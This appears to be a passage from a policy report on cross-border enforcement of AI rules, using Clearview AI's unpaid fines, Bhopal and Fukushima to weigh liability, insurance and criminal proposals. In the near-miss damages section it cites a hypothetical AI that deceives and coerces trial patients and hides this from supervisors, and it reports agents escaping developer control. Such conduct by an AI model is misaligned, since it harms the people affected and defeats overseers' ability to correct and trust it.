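3. If the company evades, the government strengthens enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
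4. If enforcement becomes too costly for the company, it can leave the market.

Suppose a market is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, compliance costs $200 million, and evasion costs $50 million in legal and technical work. The developer will evade the rule if it expects the government to tolerate evasion. If the government raises the cost of evasion to $300 million, the developer will comply. It will leave only if both compliance and evasion cost more than the $1 billion it earns there.

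The government also has to weigh the drawbacks of stronger enforcement, which costs money and may provoke the company's home government. If the company leaves, citizens lose a useful product. A company that persuades officials it would leave may therefore get a weaker rule without having to prove it. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate its costs, which only it knows precisely.

Another government may then offer weaker rules to attract investment, and the company can use that offer to bargain with the first government. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. One large market's rules may spread to other countries (the Brussels effect), as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or the rules may diverge so far that companies have to build separate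 products or abandon some markets.

The researchers expect mostly fragmentation, with cooperation among countries that share interests. They think the Trump administration's 2025 order removing federal AI safety measures may encourage companies to move to the United States. But most frontier developers outside China were already there. A more immediate effect is that other governments now find it harder to justify strict rules of their own. Companies can also influence a regulator without threatening to leave, and the researchers say Mistral partly succeeded in doing so in the EU.

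European AI rules are more likely to protect people outside Europe if they change how a model behaves than if they only require paperwork. Schwab and colleagues present arguments for and against the idea that such rules spread abroad. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to European customers, which costs little. But if the rules require changes to the model itself, building a second version may cost more than selling the safer one worldwide.

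### The fear of losing the race

Governments may weaken their rules even if no company threatens to leave, because they fear that a rival country will build powerful AI first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that the case for deregulating depends on three assumptions: that a country can keep its lead, that safety rules slow development, and that being ahead makes the country safer.

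The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules takes a lasting risk for a short advantage. A few months' lead might be decisive if AI systems begin to improve themselves, but self-improvement would also make an accident during those months more dangerous, so this possibility is a poor argument for removing the rules.

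The second assumption is easier to test in other industries. Economists have long asked whether strict environmental laws drive factories to "pollution havens", countries with weaker laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* relies on a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato of studies on trade, jobs, productivity and factory location. They found that strict rules can have small harmful effects in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers matter much more to where companies invest.

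Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review of environmental rules supports the view that most AI developers would not move abroad in response to moderate safety rules. It gives less support to the claim that regulation pays for itself. Environmental rules encourage cleaner technology, the review found, but the benefits to regulated companies do not appear to outweigh their costs.

The comparison with polluting factories is limited in two ways. A company can move a training run to rented chips much faster than it can move a steelworks. A small average effect is also much less reassuring about the worst case than about jobs and investment. If 2 per cent of factories leave for a pollution haven, the law still cleans up the other 98 per cent, but a single AI developer working without safeguards could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

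### Models that cross borders without their developers

If a developer publishes an open-weight model, work on that model can move abroad without the company relocating. The developer can obey every law in its own country while people elsewhere retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The governments of those other countries have no control over the developer.

Export controls on chips do little to prevent this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which one or two servers with eight modern chips each could hold. Those 8 to 16 chips are far fewer than the 760 H100s in the American rule, which is meant to limit the training of powerful models, not the use of existing ones.

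The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly placed US export controls on model weights themselves. The controls covered only weights that a developer kept private, and the government never enforced them. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule also removed these controls.

Governments can still prosecute someone who carries out a cyberattack with an open-weight model, order websites in their territory to stop hosting the model, and regulate companies that sell access to it. These measures reduce casual misuse, but a determined attacker can keep a private copy or download one from a website abroad.

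Open weights also have safety benefits. Researchers can examine a model without asking its developer's permission, and the study of Blackwell traces was possible only because Chinese companies had published their models. For most models, these benefits may well outweigh the danger. But if a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, releasing it would be an irreversible mistake, so a law would have to prevent the release before anyone downloaded the model. Only the developer's own country can reliably do that, so every other country depends on its decision.

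## Clearview AI and fines that go unpaid

Clearview AI was in New York from the start, so it never had to move abroad to escape European regulators. The company collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, privacy authorities in four EU countries and Britain fined it, and none of them is known to have received any money. Their difficulty was in collecting the fines rather than detecting the conduct, which the New York Times had exposed in 2020.

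Clearview's software turns each face into a code that represents its features. A customer uploads a photograph, and the system returns pictures with similar codes, along with links to the pages where they appeared. Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The harm is to privacy and is far from catastrophic, so the case shows whether regulators can collect a penalty from a company in another country, but not whether a penalty could match the damage from a disaster.

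### Seven decisions

The authorities acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and its British version. The GDPR requires a legal basis for handling personal data and gives extra protection to biometric data, such as the codes for faces. It covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

| Country | Date | Fine | Order | Position in late 2026 |
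|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data | No appeal, no known payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete it | Appeal still in the courts |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data | No appeal, no known payment |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data without a legal basis and delete it | No appeal, no known payment |
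| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | None (penalty for ignoring the first order) | No appeal, no known payment |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative | No appeal |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations | No appeal, no known payment |

The EU fines total €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists, found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid none of this. Six months later, noyb reported that the company was still ignoring the EU authorities and had not challenged any of their decisions. No payment has become public since.

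France's regulator gave Clearview two months to obey its first order and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that, as IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports. The company sent no proof that it had complied, and the regulator charged it for 52 days. The Dutch authority then imposed the largest fine against Clearview. It treated the violations as deliberate because the company had continued despite the earlier sanctions, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024).

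Officials told Solomon that the Greek authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value. One of them said, "We don't expect to get the payment."

### Why a fine stops at the border

To collect a fine, an authority must first notify the company. The GDPR requires a foreign company like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did. Greece therefore sent the papers through its foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, a consular document recorded that nobody from Clearview had come to collect them. Italy also tried to notify Clearview through its own consulate and got no reply.

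The authority then needs assets it can seize, and Greek officials cannot take money from a bank account in New York. The Greek tax office normally collects such fines, but the privacy authority told Solomon that it could not even register Clearview's fine for collection, because the company has no economic activity in Europe.

That leaves the American courts, which have long refused to enforce foreign penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". The Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to compensate a private person. A privacy fine goes to the state and punishes a breach of public rules, so it is penal under that test.

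New York has also put the rule into a statute. Its courts generally enforce foreign judgments for money, but the New York State Senate's *Section 5302 Applicability* excludes any judgment that is "a fine or penalty". In 2024 a New York appeals court overturned a lower court's ruling and applied this exclusion to fines from the court of the Cayuga Nation, a Native American nation within the state, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *The Judgments Issued by the Nation Court*. The exclusion would probably also prevent a Greek or Dutch regulator from collecting a fine through New York's courts.

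Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority's board, was more hopeful. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that he suggested the US Federal Trade Commission could formally notify Clearview, after which an American judge could order it to cooperate. Notification would solve Italy's first problem, but the rule against enforcing foreign fines would still apply. France's regulator has reportedly approached the Commission too. The Commission could investigate Clearview under American law, but that would not make the French fine enforceable in the United States.

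A treaty could override the rule, but the EU and the United States have none for privacy fines. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, commissioned a study that identified the problem in 2021, before any of these fines. The study suggested agreements between regulators, and treating serious violations more like cross-border crimes. When the board published it in April 2023 as *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations against entities*, Clearview had already ignored fines from three EU countries.

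The courts have a good reason for refusing. If New York collected every foreign fine, an authoritarian government could fine a New York newspaper for its reporting and have American officials seize the money. Enforcing only the fair laws would require judges to pass judgment on other governments' policies.

Private claims have better prospects. If a Greek court awarded a woman damages against Clearview, the New York exclusion for fines would not apply. However, New York courts also refuse to enforce a judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant, and Clearview would argue that it does no business in Greece and is therefore outside the Greek court's jurisdiction.

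### Does European law apply to Clearview at all?

Clearview argues that the EU authorities had no power over it, because it has no office or customers in the EU and does nothing there that would bring it under the GDPR. Its chief legal officer said the Dutch decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, said it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show who is French.

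The second argument is weak. Clearview's product finds every picture of a person from a single photograph, so the company could at least delete the data of anyone who asked. It also told the privacy authority in Hamburg that it had deleted certain data. The first argument is more serious, because it concerns whether a country can regulate a company merely for collecting information about that country's residents.

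Clearview has put that argument to judges only in Britain. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators, accepted that the law could apply to a company abroad whose work related to monitoring people in Britain, but it cancelled the fine. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that Clearview served only law-enforcement and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors, and that the tribunal held that such work lay outside the subject matter of the GDPR.

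The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. Clearview had argued that regulating it would interfere with the policing of other countries. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) rejected this argument and held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. A private company does not qualify for the exclusion just because its customers are foreign governments.

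The judges also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting and sorting data can count, even if nobody is watching, when someone may later use the data to profile a person. The law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers. The ruling is a strong precedent for extraterritorial reach because it applies British law to a New York company on the basis of people who never dealt with the company.

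Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law's scope. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, told the court that it must dismiss the appeal if it finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. No judgment had been reported by early December.

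Even if the regulator wins, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, because the Upper Tribunal decided only that British law applied. The fine is already four and a half years old, and Britain cannot collect it while an appeal is pending. If the fine survives, the regulator will face the same New York courts as its EU counterparts when it tries to collect.

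Clearview has nevertheless paid lawyers to fight the British decision for years, which suggests that it thinks the decision has some force. It told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

### Pursuing directors and customers

If a company has nothing in Europe to seize, regulators can try to punish the people who run it. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the Dutch authority, as saying in 2024 that directors are already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, can stop it and don't. Clearview's earlier fines from several countries make it easier to prove that its directors knew. The authority confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was investigating them, and it has asked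 Dutch legislators to consider criminal penalties.

A personal fine, like a company fine, is hard to collect if the director lives in New York, but a prison sentence could be enforced if the director travels to Europe. On 28 October 2025, noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act provides for up to a year in prison for some violations. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, but if they did, they could use EU-wide procedures. A manager who stayed in the United States would be safe unless American authorities agreed to extradite them, but could no longer visit Paris or Rome without risking arrest.

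The arrest of Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging service Telegram from Dubai, suggests that the threat of personal liability can work. In October 2022 Germany fined Telegram about €5 million, after struggling to deliver official letters to the company in Dubai. In August 2024 French police arrested Durov at an airport near Paris over crimes committed by Telegram's users. The next month Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who break its rules, in response to valid legal requests. But the French allegations involved drug trafficking and images of child abuse, and prosecutors may be less willing to arrest someone for a privacy violation. Personal liability also depends on an executive choosing to travel.

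Regulators can also act against customers, who are usually much easier to reach. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview. The Dutch authority has warned that organisations in the Netherlands face heavy fines if they do the same. Clearview blocked trial access from European internet addresses after the Italian decision, according to Biometric Update's *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion*. European law has therefore done much to keep the product out of Europe, but Europeans' faces are still in the database. A company with no European customers also has even less for a regulator to seize.

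In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. One state's law thus changed how the company does business, which European fines of €95.7 million did not do.

Courts in Clearview's home country could not guarantee payment either. In a separate American case, Clearview agreed to give the people suing it a 23 per cent stake in the company because it lacked the cash for a conventional settlement. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, calling its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

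### Which AI developers are out of reach

Fines would be much easier to collect from most leading AI developers than from Clearview. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and many paying customers in Europe. If one of them refused to pay a fine under the AI Act, a court could freeze its European accounts or order its customers to pay the state instead of the company. The experts Solomon consulted also thought that the EU could hold Google, Amazon and Meta to account because those companies are established there.

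A laboratory that used its models only internally, or sold them only to its own government, would be much more like Clearview. It might not even owe a fine. The GDPR covers Clearview because its database includes people in the EU, but the AI Act has no similar rule for a company that keeps its models and their output out of the EU.

Regulators may be unable to collect fines from open-weight developers. A company that offers a model for download in Europe can fall under the AI Act even if it charges nothing. If it has no European staff or revenue, regulators could fine it but would have nothing to seize. Smaller operators may be even harder to pursue. PimEyes, another face-search company, is believed to be registered in Belize, and the journalists found similar services that hide their owners and take payment in cryptocurrency. An anonymous group could not afford to train a frontier model,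 but it could remove the safeguards from an open-weight one and publish the result.

The US government also has little reason to help Europe punish Clearview. The company has reportedly won $9 million in federal contracts, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement is one of its main customers. An AI developer that supplies its country's armed forces might receive similar protection.

Governments cooperate much more readily on serious crime than on privacy. If an American company's model killed people in Europe, American prosecutors would have strong reasons of their own to act. But rules meant to prevent such a disaster are closer to privacy rules, because a developer that skips a required safety test has not yet hurt anyone, and its own government may not consider that an offence.

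## Penalising catastrophes: Bhopal, Fukushima and proposals for AI liability

European regulators could not collect from Clearview because its money was in another country. Victims of a catastrophe may face a harder problem, because their losses can exceed everything the company responsible owns anywhere. Chemical and nuclear accidents have caused losses that large, and courts have spent decades deciding who should pay for them.

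### Bhopal, 1984

Around midnight on 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and spread through the poor neighbourhoods around it. India's Supreme Court used a figure of about 3,000 deaths in 1989, and the official count later rose to 5,295. Amnesty International's *India* (2024) puts the toll at more than 22,000, including people who died early in the years that followed. Official records list 568,292 injured, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*.

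The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, and the American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 per cent of that firm. Lawyers filed 145 cases in American federal courts, as Krishnan (2020) recounts in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*. India passed a law that made its government the victims' only representative, and the government then also sued Union Carbide in New York.

In 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed all these cases under forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a court turn away a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. Most of the witnesses and documents were in India, and Keenan wrote in *In Re* (United States District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1986) that Indian courts could judge the cause of the leak far better than American ones. A court in California could use the same doctrine to turn away foreign victims of an American AI model.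 Those victims would have a better argument for keeping their case in California than the Bhopal victims had for staying in New York, because much of the evidence would be on the developer's own computers.

Keenan made Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts and agree that an Indian judgment would be enforceable in the United States. An appeals court struck out the second condition in 1987. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987), the judges thought it unnecessary because New York generally recognises foreign awards of damages. Union Carbide kept the right to object in New York if an Indian court treated it unfairly.

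India sued again in Bhopal, this time for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, before any trial, Union Carbide settled for $470 million. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) explains why the court had accepted so much less. Survivors needed money urgently. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, while the settlement was worth about 7.5 billion. To collect a larger judgment, India would have had to return to the American courts, where the company could have argued that India's unusually strict liability rule violated its right to due process.

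Union Carbide had annual sales of about $9.5 billion, so it could probably have paid several times the settlement. It was protected because the plant was in another country and a subsidiary ran it. An AI developer could protect itself in a similar way by giving its riskiest work to a small company abroad.

The settlement came to about $820 for each person in the official count of dead and injured. Interest and a stronger dollar enlarged the fund, and officials eventually paid out more than 30 billion rupees. In 1991 India's Supreme Court told the government to cover any shortfall and to buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, but the government never bought the insurance. In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more, and by 2022 it wanted at least 122 billion rupees. The court refused in March 2023 because it found no legal principle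 that would let it enlarge a settlement without proof of fraud. It also called the government's failure to buy the insurance gross negligence. Amnesty International regards the settlement as wholly inadequate, while the court pointed out that the fund had once had a surplus.

Prosecutors had little more success. Police arrested Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, when he visited Bhopal days after the leak, but a court gave him bail and he flew home. In 1987 prosecutors charged him with culpable homicide, which carried up to ten years in prison, but he never returned to face trial. The United States refused to extradite him in 2004, and he died in Florida in 2014. Frontline's *Culpable leadership* (2014) puts much of the blame on Indian officials for pursuing him half-heartedly. India's attorney general had advised in 2001 that there was too little evidence of what Anderson knew about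 the cause of the leak.

India's Supreme Court had meanwhile reduced the charge against the Indian managers to negligence. In 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, a court convicted seven of them. Epatko (2010), in *Seven Convicted in Deadly 1984 Bhopal Gas Leak in India*, reports that they were sentenced to two years in prison and fined about $2,175 each, but were released on bail soon after the verdict.

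### Fukushima, 2011

Japan had a law meant to prevent this kind of outcome. Under a 1961 act, the operator of a nuclear plant is solely liable for an accident, without limit and even if it was not at fault. Few other countries impose unlimited liability on operators. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Regulatory and Institutional Framework for Nuclear Activities* (2024), an operator must also set aside financial security before running a plant.

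On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. The law required financial security of 120 billion yen, according to the industry association JAIF. Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) gives a total cost 195 times as large. TEPCO's liability was legally unlimited, but the company could not pay the full cost. At the end of that March, its assets exceeded its debts by only about 1.6 trillion yen, less than 7 per cent of the total.

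The government therefore set up a state-backed fund under a 2011 law to help operators pay compensation above their security. In July 2012 the fund put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took 50.11 per cent of the voting rights, as Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control* (2012) reports. By March 2026 TEPCO had received 11.48 trillion yen from the fund, according to Japan IR. The government plans to recover the money over several decades, partly from TEPCO and partly from Japan's other nuclear operators, which were not involved in the accident.

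TEPCO's owners lost most of the value of their shares, which fell from more than 2,000 yen to less than 200, and the company is still paying for the disaster. In 2025 it recorded a special loss of 903 billion yen for future work on removing melted fuel, according to The Nation's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning*. But the government could not let the company collapse, because Tokyo needed electricity and the victims needed someone to pay them. If hospitals and banks came to depend on one developer's AI models, its government might rescue it for similar reasons, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from a disaster.

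The Japanese courts mostly had to decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. A government body's 2002 earthquake assessment implied that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site. TEPCO employees testified that the company had delayed protective work. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel voted twice to put three former executives on trial, partly over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The courts doubted that the assessment was reliable and acquitted the defendants. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* reports that the Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025.

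Shareholders had also sued on the company's behalf. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, or roughly $90 billion, which was more than they could ever have paid. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, ruling that the tsunami had not been foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, since experts still cannot predict tsunamis (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*).

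The government has fared better in court than TEPCO. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, and lower courts have followed it. In September 2026 a court in Osaka heard a claim by 221 evacuees for 2.9 billion yen. In *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 张 (2026) reports for the Xinhua news agency that the judges ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total. They did not order the government to pay anything, reasoning that stricter supervision would hardly have prevented the accident.

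### A cap on liability in the United States

When the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Act caps what operators owe but requires them to arrange the money in advance. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do.

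| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit on the operator's liability | None | About $16 billion, shared by the industry |
| Money arranged before an accident | ¥120 billion (about $0.8 billion) | About $16 billion |
| Who pays the rest | The operator, with state support | Congress decides |

The capped system thus provides about twenty times as much ready money as the unlimited one, but its $16 billion would cover only about a tenth of the cost of Fukushima. American operators have never had to use the shared layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, all within the first layer of insurance.

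Japan's power companies have also asked for a cap on liability. JAIF explains that the government kept liability unlimited because people living near the plants and the wider public would not have accepted a law that relieved the operator of responsibility.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that an American-style liability cap would be a mistake for AI. Nuclear law can concentrate on paying victims because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk themselves, which would give them a reason to learn how.

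The international nuclear liability conventions also address harm that crosses borders. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, and other member countries recognise the judgments. This would be difficult to copy for AI, because a reactor has one operator and one location, while a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and sell it in ten countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a similar example and finds it unsettled whether the foreign company that built the underlying model would be liable at all. Tran sees some promise in international compensation funds, but doubts that rival powers racing to build AI would agree to them.

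### Why a company ignores part of the harm

Steven Shavell worked out how limited assets affect safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company has assets A and an accident would cause harm H. If the harm is greater than the assets, the company loses only its assets, so it takes as much care as if the harm were the smaller of the two. If it spends x on safety and the chance of an accident is then p(x), it will choose the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

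x + p(x) × min(A, H)

The best choice for society would minimise x + p(x) × H, which counts all of the harm.

Suppose a developer can spend $2 billion to cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so society gains $5 billion from a $2 billion precaution. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, its expected loss falls only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. It would spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion, so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $400 billion.

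Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth much more than that, so the largest developers may have enough at stake to take this precaution. However, a company's market value is mostly expected future profits, which may vanish after a disaster. The owners would still fear losing that value, but victims could not collect it. Some harms would also exceed the value of any company. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

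Limited assets also remove a developer's incentive to make a disaster smaller. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $800 billion. But the developer, with $100 billion in assets, would go bankrupt either way, so the system would be worth nothing to it.

Like the simple deterrence condition, this model leaves out conscience and reputation, which make executives more careful, and competition, which can make them less careful.

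### Damages for near misses

Courts might solve part of this problem by making a developer pay for the risk while it still can. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for that risk.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough willing patients, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Suppose the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

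The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit were certain to happen. If they were not, the award has to be larger, just as a fine does when some breaches go unpunished:

award = expected harm from a catastrophe ÷ chance of a near miss that leads to an award

A model with a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 per cent, the award must be $100 billion. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the award must be $1 trillion, which no company could realistically pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns even though no catastrophe has happened.

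Weil accepts that his plan works badly if such warnings are rare, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be. Events in 2026 partly support him, since OpenAI alone admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. But hacking incidents provide little evidence about how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. That kind of disaster might happen without any earlier, smaller harm that someone could sue over.

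The plan also needs changes in the law, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The size of the awards may be a harder problem, because an ordinary statute cannot override constitutional limits on them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to 1.

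Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary wildly, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that every safety rule depends on some estimate of the risk, stated or not. A jury would at least estimate the risk after seeing how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess in advance.

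A company facing a $100 billion award for a near miss would also have a very strong reason to hide it. A law could punish concealment severely and reduce the award for developers who report promptly, but that would work only if someone could discover the concealment. An award also depends on the victim wanting to sue, and Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing.

### Making competitors share the cost

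Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay in full, the others should cover the rest. Similarly, when an American insurance company fails, a state guaranty association collects money from other insurers to pay its customers' claims. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue.

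Suppose ten developers are each worth $100 billion, and one of them considers the $2 billion precaution from the earlier example. Its own expected loss still falls by only $0.5 billion. But the other nine now stand to lose everything too if the disaster happens, so their combined expected loss falls by $4.5 billion. The nine would therefore gain by paying for the precaution, but only by sharing the cost, since none would gain enough to pay for it alone.

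Friedman therefore expects companies to monitor one another and to agree on common safety practices, including outside audits. He suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law to remove the legal risk. Nuclear power offers some evidence that such cooperation can work. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect and grade its members' plants. The operators feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and regulators against all of them, and this was probably a stronger motive than their shared liability.

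The main objection is moral hazard, meaning that a company may take more risks if others will pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. The company then loses as much as it would under ordinary liability. But he notes that bankruptcy might destroy a developer close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. The law could instead treat the others' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

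Shared liability may work less well across borders. An American law could make Google pay for a disaster caused by OpenAI, but it could not easily collect from DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. American companies would bear a cost that their Chinese competitors did not. They would also have to inspect each other's most valuable secrets to know whether a competitor was being careful, which few would welcome.

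### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most countries must have insurance, partly because many of them could not pay for a serious accident. Weil suggests that AI developers should have to buy it too, with more cover for more dangerous models. To deploy a model, a developer would have to convince an insurer that the model was safe enough, or show that it had the money to cover the risk itself. The insurer would have a financial reason to be cautious, and the developer would pay for the risk from the start.

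But insurers can also run out of money. They set prices by studying past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to study. Private insurance could help with ordinary harms and perhaps a $1 billion cyberattack, but no insurer could cover a $1 trillion one.

Trout proposes making the government the insurer. A developer would have to pay a fee based on the expected cost of a disaster each time it trained a model above a certain size. In the earlier example, the fee would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. A developer worth $100 billion would save $5 billion in fees by spending $2 billion on the precaution, so it would take it. The size of its assets would no longer distort the decision, because the developer would pay before any harm occurred.

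The fee is hard to set. American nuclear operators used to pay the government for similar protection, and their fees depended on a plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. He would instead base the fee on a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, and use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and under certain assumptions, answering honestly earns them the most.

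Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would have independent experts outnumber developers in the survey and could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. He would also fine companies that coordinated their answers. These safeguards deal with dishonest answers better than mistaken ones. If the experts' estimates of the risk range from one in a million to one in ten, their average may be badly wrong. Someone would also have to check that a developer had taken the precautions that earned it a lower fee.

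The government could spend the fees on safety research. Trout would let developers choose which projects to support and have the government add more money to projects with many contributors. Under ordinary liability, a company that funds such research bears the full cost, even though its competitors also benefit.

### Criminal penalties for managers

Criminal law is attractive when a company could never pay for the harm it causes, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company or its insurer. But prosecutions over Bhopal produced only short sentences, long after the disaster, and those over Fukushima produced no convictions.

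An AI executive would find it harder than TEPCO's executives did to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. According to Friedman, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. But a general warning is not enough for a conviction. A prosecutor would probably have to show that a manager knew, or should have known, about a specific danger in a specific model, and the defence could call experts who had thought that model safe.

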